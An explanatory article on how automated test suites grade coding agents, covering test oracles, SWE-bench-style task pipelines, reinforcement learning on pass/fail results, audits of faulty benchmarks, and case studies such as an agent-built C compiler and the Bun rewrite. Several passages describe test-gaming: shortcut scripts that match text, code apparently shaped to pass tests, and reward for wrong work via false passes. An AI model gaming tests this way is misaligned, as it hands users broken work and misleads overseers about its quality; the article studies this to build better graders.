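# Automated test suites as graders for large software projects

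## How tests grade code, and why coding became trainable

An automated test suite is a collection of small programs that run another program and report whether each behaviour they check passes or fails. Software companies have relied on these suites since the early 2000s, mostly to catch mistakes when engineers change working code. AI developers now also use them to score the work of coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands in steps until they declare a task finished. A suite used this way is a grader, the term for anything that turns an agent's finished work into a score. Scores rank models on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing them) and determine which behaviour a model learns during training.

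So far, tests have mostly been used to grade small changes, such as bug fixes or new features of tens or hundreds of lines. Developers now want agents to build software that would take people weeks, and it is much less clear what a passing test suite shows about a project of that size. The problem is easiest to see by starting with a single function.

### One function, three tests

Take a program that a lending library uses to keep track of loans. Somewhere inside it a function computes the fine for a late book. The library's rule allows three days of grace, then charges 20 cents a day, up to 10 euros:

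```python
def fine(days_late):
    chargeable = max(0, days_late - 3)
    return min(20 * chargeable, 1000)   # in cents
```

A unit test checks this one part by itself:

```python
def test_fine_after_grace_period():
    assert fine(5) == 40
```

Five days late, minus three days of grace, leaves two days at 20 cents each, or 40 cents. The test passes if the function returns 40 and fails if it returns anything else. In *Testing Overview*, a chapter on testing at Google, Bender writes that every automated test sets up an environment, calls the system with a known input and verifies the result. Bender's example is a calculator that must return −3 when it subtracts 5 from 2.

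An integration test checks several parts working together. For the library, it might store a loan in a temporary database with a due date of 1 March, record the book's return on 6 March, and then check that the borrower's balance is 40 cents. This test can fail even if the `fine` function is correct, for instance because the code that calls it counts days from the date of borrowing. An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a user would. It starts the server, opens the page in a real browser, logs in as a librarian, scans the book back in and checks that the screen shows a charge of 40 cents. This test also fails if a button it needs doesn't work.

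Wider tests check more of the system. Google's *Larger Testing* notes that end-to-end tests typically involve several real dependencies and fewer "test doubles", the lightweight stand-ins that replace things like a database. Bender recounts that Google's engineers at first preferred tests of whole systems, then moved towards smaller ones because the big ones were slower, less reliable and harder to debug. Some tests are flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Flaky tests are a nuisance for an engineering team, and when they are used for grading, identical work can get different scores.

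### Where the right answer comes from

The number 40 in the unit test came from the library's written rule. Testers call such a source a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden in 1978 and define an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. A formal specification can serve as an oracle, and so can an earlier version of the same program. When neither exists, the last resort is a person who knows what the program should do. Even the library's rule doesn't cover every case. If a book falls due the day before the library closes for two weeks, the rule as stated doesn't determine the correct result, so whoever writes that test has to ask somebody or guess.

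A test-based grader can go wrong in two ways. In a false pass it accepts wrong work: a function that returns 40 for every late book passes the unit test above. In a false fail it rejects right work, as when the end-to-end test searches the screen for "€0.40" and a perfectly good program displays "40 cents". (*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* has the older names from decision theory, the "miss" and the "false alarm".)

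Barr and colleagues formally define what makes a test oracle sound or complete. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the oracle accepts some observed behaviour *a*, and let *G*(*a*) mean that an ideal, all-knowing oracle would accept it. Then *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything correct. They write that an oracle cannot, in general, be both. An exact check rejects more wrong programs, but it also rejects correct programs that do the task slightly differently.

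These definitions concern only behaviour that the tests observe. A suite with a flawless oracle can still pass wrong work if no test tries an input on which the work is wrong. The function that always returns 40 passes because the suite tries only one input, for which 40 is the right answer.

### From a merged change to a graded task

Training an agent takes many tasks, each with its own tests, and writing them all by hand would be slow. Open-source software offered an alternative. Most open-source projects are on GitHub, where each project keeps its code in a repository. Users report bugs or request features in "issues". A developer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Careful developers include new tests with the change.

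Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) recognised in *SWE-bench* that such a record already holds the three things a graded task needs: a problem statement, a reference answer and a way to check other answers. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran the tests to filter out candidates that did not behave properly, which left 2,294 tasks. Nearly every later benchmark and training set of this type follows the same method.

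Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, automated the recipe at Alibaba's Qwen team, and their pipeline shows the steps clearly.

1. A language model splits the merged change in two. The *fix patch* holds the changes to the program, and the *test patch* holds the changes to its tests. If there are no tests, the pipeline drops the pull request.
2. The pipeline restores the repository to its state before the fix and adds only the new tests.
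3. A "building agent" installs whatever the project needs to run and writes a short script, `evaluation.sh`. The script runs the developers' tests or, where those have no simple way to start, tests that the agent writes itself. It reports one thing, an exit code: zero for a pass, any other number for a fail.
4. The pipeline runs the script on the old code, where it must fail, and again with the fix in place, where it must pass. If either result is wrong, the building agent learns of the failure and tries again.
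5. The task is ready. The agent that has to solve it receives the issue and the old code without the fix, and the script judges what it hands in.

The repeated attempts in the fourth step raised the share of pull requests that became working tasks from 82.6% to 94% on a sample Chen and colleagues had set aside. In the double check, a failure on the old code shows that the tests detect a missing fix, and a pass on the new code shows that at least one solution exists.

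A script can satisfy the double check, failing before the fix and passing after it, without running the program at all, just by searching the source files for a line of text that the fix introduces. Such a script would pass a broken program that contained the line and fail a working one that solved the problem another way. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model inspect every script and reject those that only match text. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the tasks, 85% of the scripts on a trial set satisfied the double check, but only 77.8% also passed the inspection, so about one in twelve of the scripts that satisfied the check relied on a shortcut.

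Tests that come with a fix cover the new behaviour, but the fix can also break existing behaviour, so SWE-bench uses two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the change. If the library decided to stop fining children, a new test that a child's fine is zero would be fail-to-pass. The old test for `fine(5)` would be pass-to-pass, and it would catch an agent that removed fines for everybody. A submission counts as solved only if it passes every test in both groups.

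Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 additional tests per task for existing behaviour, but only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. In the other 60%, only one test checks the new behaviour.

Under this recipe, correct code can also fail because of a name. If a fix introduces a function called `waive_fine` and the new tests call it by that name, an agent that wrote `cancel_fine` fails even if its code works. Jimenez and colleagues threw out tasks whose tests call functions that the fix created, since even a human developer could not guess the name. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor from the company Scale AI, kept such tasks and put the expected names in the instructions. This approach keeps more of the interesting tasks, because new names come from new features.

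The scale has grown greatly. Chen and colleagues began with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, filtered them down to about a million candidates, and ended with 807,693 tasks from some 53,000 repositories in many programming languages. The average script is 28 lines long. They concede that some task descriptions are vague and some tests do not match them. The automatic judge they built to find the bad tasks was right on 79% of a human-labelled set.

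### Training on the verdict

SWE-bench began as a way to measure models, and the first results were discouraging. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. But a grader that can rank models can also be used to train them.

The simplest method is to collect attempts that pass the tests and train a model to imitate them. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built about 8,100 tasks and had an existing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempt some of them. They then trained open models on 3,321 successful attempts. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 7.0% to 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. Chen and colleagues trained a stronger model on 500,000 passing attempts, and its score on the same benchmark rose from 50.3% to over 61%.

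Imitation needs somebody else's successes. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts. It tries the same task several times, and the attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The grader gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. Training then adjusts the model so that the steps in the passing attempts become more likely and the steps in the failing ones less so. A common version subtracts the group's average from each result:

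*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

Here *r*ᵢ is the result of attempt *i*, *r̄* is the average over all attempts at that task, and *A*ᵢ sets the direction and strength of the adjustment. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25.

Every step in an attempt gets the same number, so a wasted hour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the key insight, and training can separate useful habits from accidents only over many tasks. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore ran their model on the tasks beforehand and removed those that were too easy or too hard. This filtering becomes a serious problem for very long tasks, where almost every attempt fails. Training on the remaining tasks, with up to 200 steps per attempt, raised a 30-billion-parameter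 model's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from roughly 32% to 42%.

A model learns from its grader's errors, because a false pass rewards wrong work and a false fail punishes correct work, as the Qwen team explains in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). A model that always returned 40 in the library task would receive the full reward and become slightly more likely to do something similar next time.

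Even so, coding has advantages over tasks such as writing market analyses or planning conferences, where a person has to judge the result. That takes time, and two people may well disagree. If a person had needed only ten minutes to judge each of the 500,000 passing attempts that Chen and colleagues collected, the work would have taken about 83,000 hours, or some forty years full-time, not counting the failed attempts. A script can grade attempts automatically and, unless a test is flaky, gives the same result every time it runs. A computer can also reset a repository to exactly the same starting point for every attempt, which nobody can do with a conference or a customer. And most of the tests already existed, because developers had written them years earlier for their own purposes.

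*The Verification Horizon* describes a trade-off between how well a grader scales, how hard it is to fool, and how fully it reflects what people want. Expert human review reflects what people want and is hard to fool, but it does not scale. A language model acting as judge scales, but an agent in training can learn to exploit it. Unit tests scale and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". The Qwen team and its competitors accepted this limitation for bug fixes and still made a lot of progress.

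OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of the leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although the same audit judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. Training against tests probably explains a large part of the rise, but familiarity with the tasks can also raise scores, and the benchmark figures cannot isolate the effect of training against tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the company stopped reporting results on that benchmark in February 2026 partly because models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed.

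### Small changes and large projects

The reference fix in SWE-bench averages 32.8 changed lines. In *SWE-rebench* (2025), a set of 21,336 automatically built tasks, the median is 37. Deng and colleagues looked for bigger changes and report an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark with requests spread over several rounds, recounts the older sets by a single method and reports 14 lines for SWE-bench Verified, 170 for SWE-Bench Pro and 768 for its own tasks. Chen and colleagues, whose training set is the largest of these, discarded pull requests that touched too many files or lines, to keep out "overly complex or noisy tasks".

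Building a new system differs from a SWE-bench task in more than size. In a SWE-bench task, the agent changes a few lines in a codebase that averages 438,000 lines and that other people have already designed, written and tested. The existing tests check that nearly everything else still works. Someone who orders a new library system from an agent has no existing tests to run and no merged fix to compare the result with. The system will have thousands of behaviours, many of which nobody will have written down. For example, it has to cope with two librarians checking in the same book at the same moment, or a power cut halfway through a return. It should also prevent borrowers from reading each other's loan histories, which the person ordering the system would probably not think to mention.

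Computer scientists knew about the underlying problem long before there were agents. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers and so has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of them. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to reveal bugs, "but never to show their absence". He also noted that if a program has *N* parts and each is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly *p*ᴺ. For a program with a thousand parts, that is about 37% if each part is 99.9% certain to be right, and about 1 in 23,000 if each is 99% certain.

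*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing can prove a program correct when the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. The famous claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is therefore slightly too strong. For example, a computer can check the `fine` function for every delay from zero days to thirty years in an instant. The library system around it has too many possible inputs for this, because its behavior depends on every loan, borrower and date in its records, and on the order in which things happened.

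Dijkstra's remedy was to reason about a program's structure rather than treat it as a black box. Test-based graders mostly do treat it as a black box, which was tolerable for a thirty-line fix because a handful of new tests and a well-tested codebase would catch most wrong answers. The Qwen team holds that predefined suites cannot cover what the user wants from long tasks, so it uses an agent to inspect the finished code, though it concedes that this check is only approximate. A suite can still be worth using without proving a program correct, provided it checks enough of the right behaviours that a program which passes is usually the one somebody wanted. How much of a project that takes weeks can a test suite check this well, and what has to judge the rest?

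## Find what already defines correct behaviour

A grader for a project of several weeks needs right answers for thousands of behaviours, and nobody has time to work them all out by hand. The person building it therefore starts by looking for something that already settles them. For the late fine, the library's written rule did this. Larger software has five common sources, listed here from the most useful to the least:

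1. An official conformance suite. The organisations that maintain programming languages and file formats often publish tests that every implementation should pass. The inputs, the right answers and the choice of what to test all come ready-made.
2. A reference implementation, meaning an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct. It gives an answer for any input, including inputs nobody has thought of yet. Its bugs count as correct too, and somebody still has to choose the inputs.
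3. Recorded behaviour of an old system. A library with ten years of loans and fines on file could feed the loans to a new program and compare the fines. If no borrower ever kept a book for a whole year, though, the records hold no answer for that case.
4. A written standard. It usually covers more cases than a set of records, but people have to interpret each clause and turn it into tests. Practice can also depart from the text. The compiler researcher Regehr (2026) quotes George Necula's complaint that the developers of Linux and Windows NT ignored the C standard and expected compilers to adapt.
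5. A plain-language description and nothing else. It settles the few behaviours it mentions, and every other test is a guess about what the customer wants.

It is debatable whether a conformance suite should come before a reference implementation, which can be used to settle far more questions. However, the people who wrote the suite have already separated required behaviour from the quirks of one program. A grader can use both where both exist.

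Even a conformance suite needs preparation. In test262, the official suite for JavaScript, most tests signal failure by raising an error. Seconds_0 (2026) found in *js262-faceoff* that a program that did nothing passed about 79% of the 91,280 cases because it never raised an error. Once the grader required proof that each test had run to its end, the same program scored zero.

Seconds_0 then gave several models eight hours, plus one to wrap up, to write a JavaScript engine from scratch in C. The engine by Claude Fable 5 passed 97.7% of the cases. QuickJS-NG, a mature engine that experts had developed over years, passed 86.2%. This doesn't make the new engine a better product, since the scored cases leave out internationalisation and compatibility with old web pages, and test speed only through a time limit. The engine by GPT-5.5 passed 45.7%, and it gave wrong results with no error message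 on all six programs of a separate benchmark.

### A C compiler in two weeks

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. C has had compilers for about fifty years, so few kinds of software have better authorities on correct behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic presented a C compiler that 16 copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had written from scratch. Carlini describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The copies ran for two weeks without internet access and chose their own tasks. The project cost just under $20,000.

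They produced a compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust. It can build the Linux kernel for three processor families, and it also compiles the SQLite and PostgreSQL databases and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, the long-established free compiler.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and how they reported results, and gave few instructions about the compiler's design. While many separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could claim a different one. After the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

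This stopped working with the Linux kernel, which is in effect one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a test oracle. A build compiles the kernel's files separately and then links them, so one kernel can combine files from two compilers. The new test program compiled a random selection of files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the files from Claude's compiler were fine. If it broke, the fault was somewhere among them, and the test program recompiled some of them with GCC and tried again. If each round rules out half of the remaining files, ten builds can narrow 1,000 files to one.

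Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files. Some files worked alone but failed in combination with another, so Carlini needed a further search to find these pairs. A conformance suite could have shown that the kernel failed to start, but not which files were responsible. Finding those took a second compiler that was known to work.

### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, installs packages and prepares code for publication. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in the language Zig. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of code, and crashes and memory leaks kept appearing. Many of these came from mistakes that the Rust compiler rejects, so Sumner decided to have agents translate the whole program into Rust. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

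When a program is translated into another language, the old program and its tests already define correct behaviour. Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same files could check either version. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the suite contains 60,624 tests on Linux, which make about 1.39 million checks. Some look for memory leaks, and others use up all the machine's network connections or start some 10,000 processes. One runs a popular web framework and checks 100 times that Bun notices a changed file.

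Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each of the 1,448 Zig files, one agent wrote a Rust version and two others looked for differences from the original. The agents turned to the tests only after the translated code compiled. Two days after the first complete run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On the eleventh day the suite passed on all six platforms, and nobody had skipped or deleted a test. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

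Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code, its coding agent, in June 2026. Willison (2026) looked inside a personal copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public.

Users and developers later found 19 faults that the old version did not have, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`, while Rust removes `debug_assert!` lines from release builds. One such line contained a step Bun needed to update web pages during development, so the feature worked in test builds but broke for some users. Another fault was a placeholder value of 64 that an agent had never replaced. It cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

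The suite also rejected a change that was arguably an improvement. One test feeds Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expects an error, because the old version would run out of memory for nested calls. The Rust version used less of this memory and read the file correctly, so it failed the test. The old version had also shipped with bugs that the suite missed. Sumner counts 128 that the Rust version fixes, including one that leaked about 3 MB of memory every time Bun bundled a project.

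### MirrorCode repeats the exercise

In both projects, an expert watched the agents and kept improving the process. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents work without such an expert. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

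The agent receives the program's documentation, some sample test inputs, and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access. Whenever the documentation is unclear, the agent can try an input on the original and see the output. The grader runs hundreds or thousands of end-to-end tests and requires output identical to the original's, including error messages. An agent that saw every test could store the answers in a table, so Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average. An attempt succeeds only if it passes all the tests, visible and hidden.

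The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. The estimate is wide, and nobody timed an engineer doing the job. For the hardest programs, the estimate is weeks to months. One attempt on a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

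At the launch in June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a solve rate of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 reached 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, and failed attempts typically still passed 90% or more of the tests, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Across all models and attempts, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt and four more had one above 99%, according to the benchmark's paper, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. The agents had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

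Sources disagree on whether any model solved the biggest programs. The Decoder reports that none did, while the passages Clark quotes count pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, as a success. The disagreement may come from the threshold for calling a program solved. Epoch AI also describes gotree as solved, although the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which falls short of Epoch AI's own rule.

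A later benchmark of the same type suggests that such work is still hard for newer models. In Vals AI's *Code Migration*, models rewrite working programs in another language. On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Vals AI has since replaced that version with one with revised test suites.

One reader commented under *The Epoch Brief* that most MirrorCode tasks consist of many small, standard functions, which the agent can write one at a time. That seems true of several of the programs, and it helps explain why a good authority is so valuable. An agent that can check each function against the original doesn't have to get weeks of work right on the first attempt.

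### What a 99% pass rate left out

Carlini describes several gaps in the compiler. Even with every optimisation on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with optimisation off. The agents had also started on an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but these were still buggy, and the demonstration used GCC's. Starting Linux on an x86 processor requires a small piece of 16-bit code. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for it and Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step.

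Most compiler tests check that a compiled program gives the right result, so a slow program can pass. An agent working through such tests has no reason to make anything fast. Carlini asked for an optimising compiler and assigned one agent to make the compiled code efficient, but the pass rate could hardly show whether that agent succeeded.

Carlini concludes that the grader for this kind of work must be "nearly perfect", because the agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. Carlini kept repairing the grader, watching for mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. Late in the two-week project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up an automatic check to block such changes.

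To save time, the agents could also run a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. Sampling is fine for quick feedback but risky as a final check. In a later round of *js262-faceoff*, Seconds_0 asked agents to improve an existing engine and disqualified any run that broke something. Five of the eight runs were disqualified, and all five had relied on samples.

Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, gave a harsher review. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) compares the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might write early in a project, and calls it real progress. But he also found parts that seemed designed to pass tests, where a human engineer would have built something general. He expected the compiler to cope badly with code outside its test suite, and thought the bugs users had reported confirmed this.

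Regehr tested this directly in March 2026, using two random C program generators from his research group. As YARPGen generates each program, it works out what the program should print. Csmith can't do this, so its users compile the same program with two compilers, or with two settings of one compiler, and compare what the compiled versions print. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that every compiler tested with Csmith sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

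In early results on the project's GitHub page, Claude's compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong. These programs are much stranger than ordinary code, so the failure rates don't carry over to everyday use, but they show how many bugs can remain when a compiler passes 99% of a test suite. Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex fix the bug. One bug concerned the expression `-8u`. In C this is an unsigned number, 4,294,967,288 on most machines, but the compiler could treat it as plain −8.

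After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs produced no error. Regehr then switched to Csmith, and about 200,000 more programs also produced none. When *n* independent tests all pass, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so here it is less than one in 60,000 for programs from each generator. The Csmith result is stronger evidence because nobody had used Csmith to find the bugs that Codex fixed.

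Regehr points out that the compiler could easily have been so specialised for its original tests that no repair would help. Eleven small fixes would not have rescued such a compiler, so Lattner's criticism probably applies to certain parts and not to the whole design. However, both generators use only a subset of C, and Regehr has no doubt that more bugs remain outside it. He describes the 11 he found as mistakes of someone who had not read the C standard closely, and doesn't think his group ever found one so basic in GCC. The agents had learned C mainly from tests and from what they remembered of other compilers, and they made beginners' mistakes in areas the tests didn't cover.

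### Somebody had already built it

In each of these projects, the software existed before the agents started. GCC's developers spent decades deciding what a C compiler should do with odd programs, and kept many of those decisions as tests. Bun's test suite came out of five years of development. In MirrorCode, the agent can check any behaviour against the original program. Even Regehr's independent check depended on existing software, since Csmith needs a second compiler for comparison and Codex could consult GCC and Clang.

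Existing software can also help an agent by being in its training data. Lattner thinks the model had clearly learned from the code of GCC and Clang, and describes large parts of the new compiler as a translation of them. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. It is therefore unclear how well the same tests would guide an agent building a kind of program it had never seen.

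Suites like these can specify months of work, as long as the work is to rebuild existing software. The people who wrote them already did the hard part of defining correct behaviour, usually without agents in mind. New software may have no existing suite to use because, as Lattner puts it, "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist."

Few projects are entirely new, though, and a grader can use a different authority for each part. In the new library system, tests can check the barcode reader against a published standard, and the fines against the old system's records if the rules haven't changed. There is probably no standard or old program that defines which staff may see a borrower's loan history, so those tests have to rely on the library's written instructions.

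## Make the tests ask for what the instructions ask for

Suppose the library's instructions include the sentence "Staff can look up a borrower's loan history." The person who writes the tests knows that the library has volunteers, takes "staff" to mean paid employees, and adds a test that the program turns volunteers away. An agent that has only the sentence may well count volunteers as staff, in which case its program fails the test even though it follows the instructions.

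If an old program existed, the agent could log in as a volunteer and see what happens. Here it has only the instructions, so any difference between them and the hidden tests can produce a wrong score. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI sorted such differences into four kinds. Here is an invented example of each:

| Mismatch | Instructions | Hidden tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require an unstated detail | Warn borrowers whose card has expired. | The page must contain the words "Card expired". | A program that displays "Your card is no longer valid" fails. |
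| The instructions omit something the tests enforce | Let borrowers renew loans online. | The program must also refuse a renewal if somebody else has reserved the book. | A program that renews every loan fails. |
| The tests check too little | Let staff search by title, author or year. | A search by title must work. | A program with a broken author search passes. |
| The instructions point the wrong way | Limit fines to 10 euros per borrower. | The limit must be 10 euros per book. | A program that follows the instructions fails. |

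Mismatches are common in tasks built from GitHub because the developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the agent doesn't see. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a solution without a function of that name crashes before any check runs. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one missing root of an equation, but the developers fixed three issues in the same change, and their tests cover all three. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a change that a developer had accidentally linked to the wrong issue, so the agent gets the description of one bug and is graded with the tests for another.

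### How many tasks are faulty

OpenAI made the first large attempt to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain still considered the result fairly clean in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025). They inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of all the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

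Eight months later OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked functions missing from the description, and another 5.1% had other faults. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out the hard tasks. About 82 of the reviewed tasks were faulty, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are.

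Strict tests also help explain why familiarity with a benchmark raises scores. One task from the web framework Django requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A careful engineer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed.

OpenAI recommended that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead, and audited that benchmark in July 2026. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, agents investigated each task several times by exploring the repository, running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the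 second, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a false pass leaves no failure to investigate. The deeper review also left out the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

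Aggarwal and Hu (2026) have since checked both benchmarks with language models in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They asked two models whether every correct solution a competent developer might write from the instructions would pass the tests, and flagged a task as too strict only if both answers were no. On tasks already known to be too strict or not, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

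To test their flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict requirements in the SWE-bench Verified tasks and regraded 2,186 failed solutions, and 61% passed. Some passed only because looser tests also accept more wrong solutions. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that nobody had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. They therefore treat the effect on scores, a gain of between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks for each of the 30 best submissions, as an upper limit.

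Estimates of the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incomplete instructions now range from 5% to 23%, mostly because researchers count different things. Wang and colleagues found 13.6% after reading the developers' discussions for all 500 tasks. They counted a description as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for more information, and they found just one task whose tests rejected solutions over the exact wording of a message. Aggarwal and Hu counted any choice that the instructions left open, including many that most developers would make in the same way. Anyone building a grader should probably use Aggarwal and Hu's stricter standard, because one unusual but correct choice is enough to make a correct solution fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

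### What mismatch does to training

Mismatch produces both false passes and false fails, and a model in training learns from both. Suppose a grader accepts a share *f* of wrong attempts and rejects a share *r* of right ones. A wrong attempt then earns *f* on average and a right one earns 1 − *r*, so the difference between them is

*J* = 1 − *f* − *r*

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that the training signal is multiplied by *J* when training subtracts the group's average, as in the method described earlier. With 10% false passes and 30% false fails, *J* is 0.6, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, wrong work gets more reward on average than correct work.

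The formula assumes that errors occur at random across attempts. Random errors largely cancel out over many attempts, and Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites experiments in which random error rates of up to 15% did little damage. But a mismatched test makes the same error every time. If a test requires the words "Card expired", a program with a different message fails on every attempt, and the model can raise its score only by guessing or remembering the wording. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports controlled experiments that deliberately flipped test results during training, but notes that they do not cover persistent blind spots of this kind.

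To test the effect of persistent false passes, Zhang trained the same small model twice on 250 short Python exercises, once with the original tests (about three per exercise) and once with about a hundred generated tests per exercise. Nearly half of the false passes under the original tests went to code with real bugs. But after 400 training steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new exercises. Most of the wrong programs contained mistakes the model already made before training, and these did not become more common. This is good evidence that a suite with many false passes does not always ruin a model. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the exercises were tiny, so it is weak evidence about agents that work for days and have far more chances to find a gap in the tests. Zhang also didn't test the effect of false fails.

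False fails can make a task impossible, in which case the failed attempts use computing time and the model learns nothing from them. A task that a model never solves may be broken rather than hard, so it is risky to assume that it is worth keeping for a stronger model. *The Verification Horizon* reports a much larger share of faulty tasks among those that one of the Qwen team's models never solved than among those it often solved. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where 41.2% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved were mismatched, against 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Most attempts at a project of several weeks fail anyway, so a success rate of zero is weak evidence of whether the task is hard or broken.

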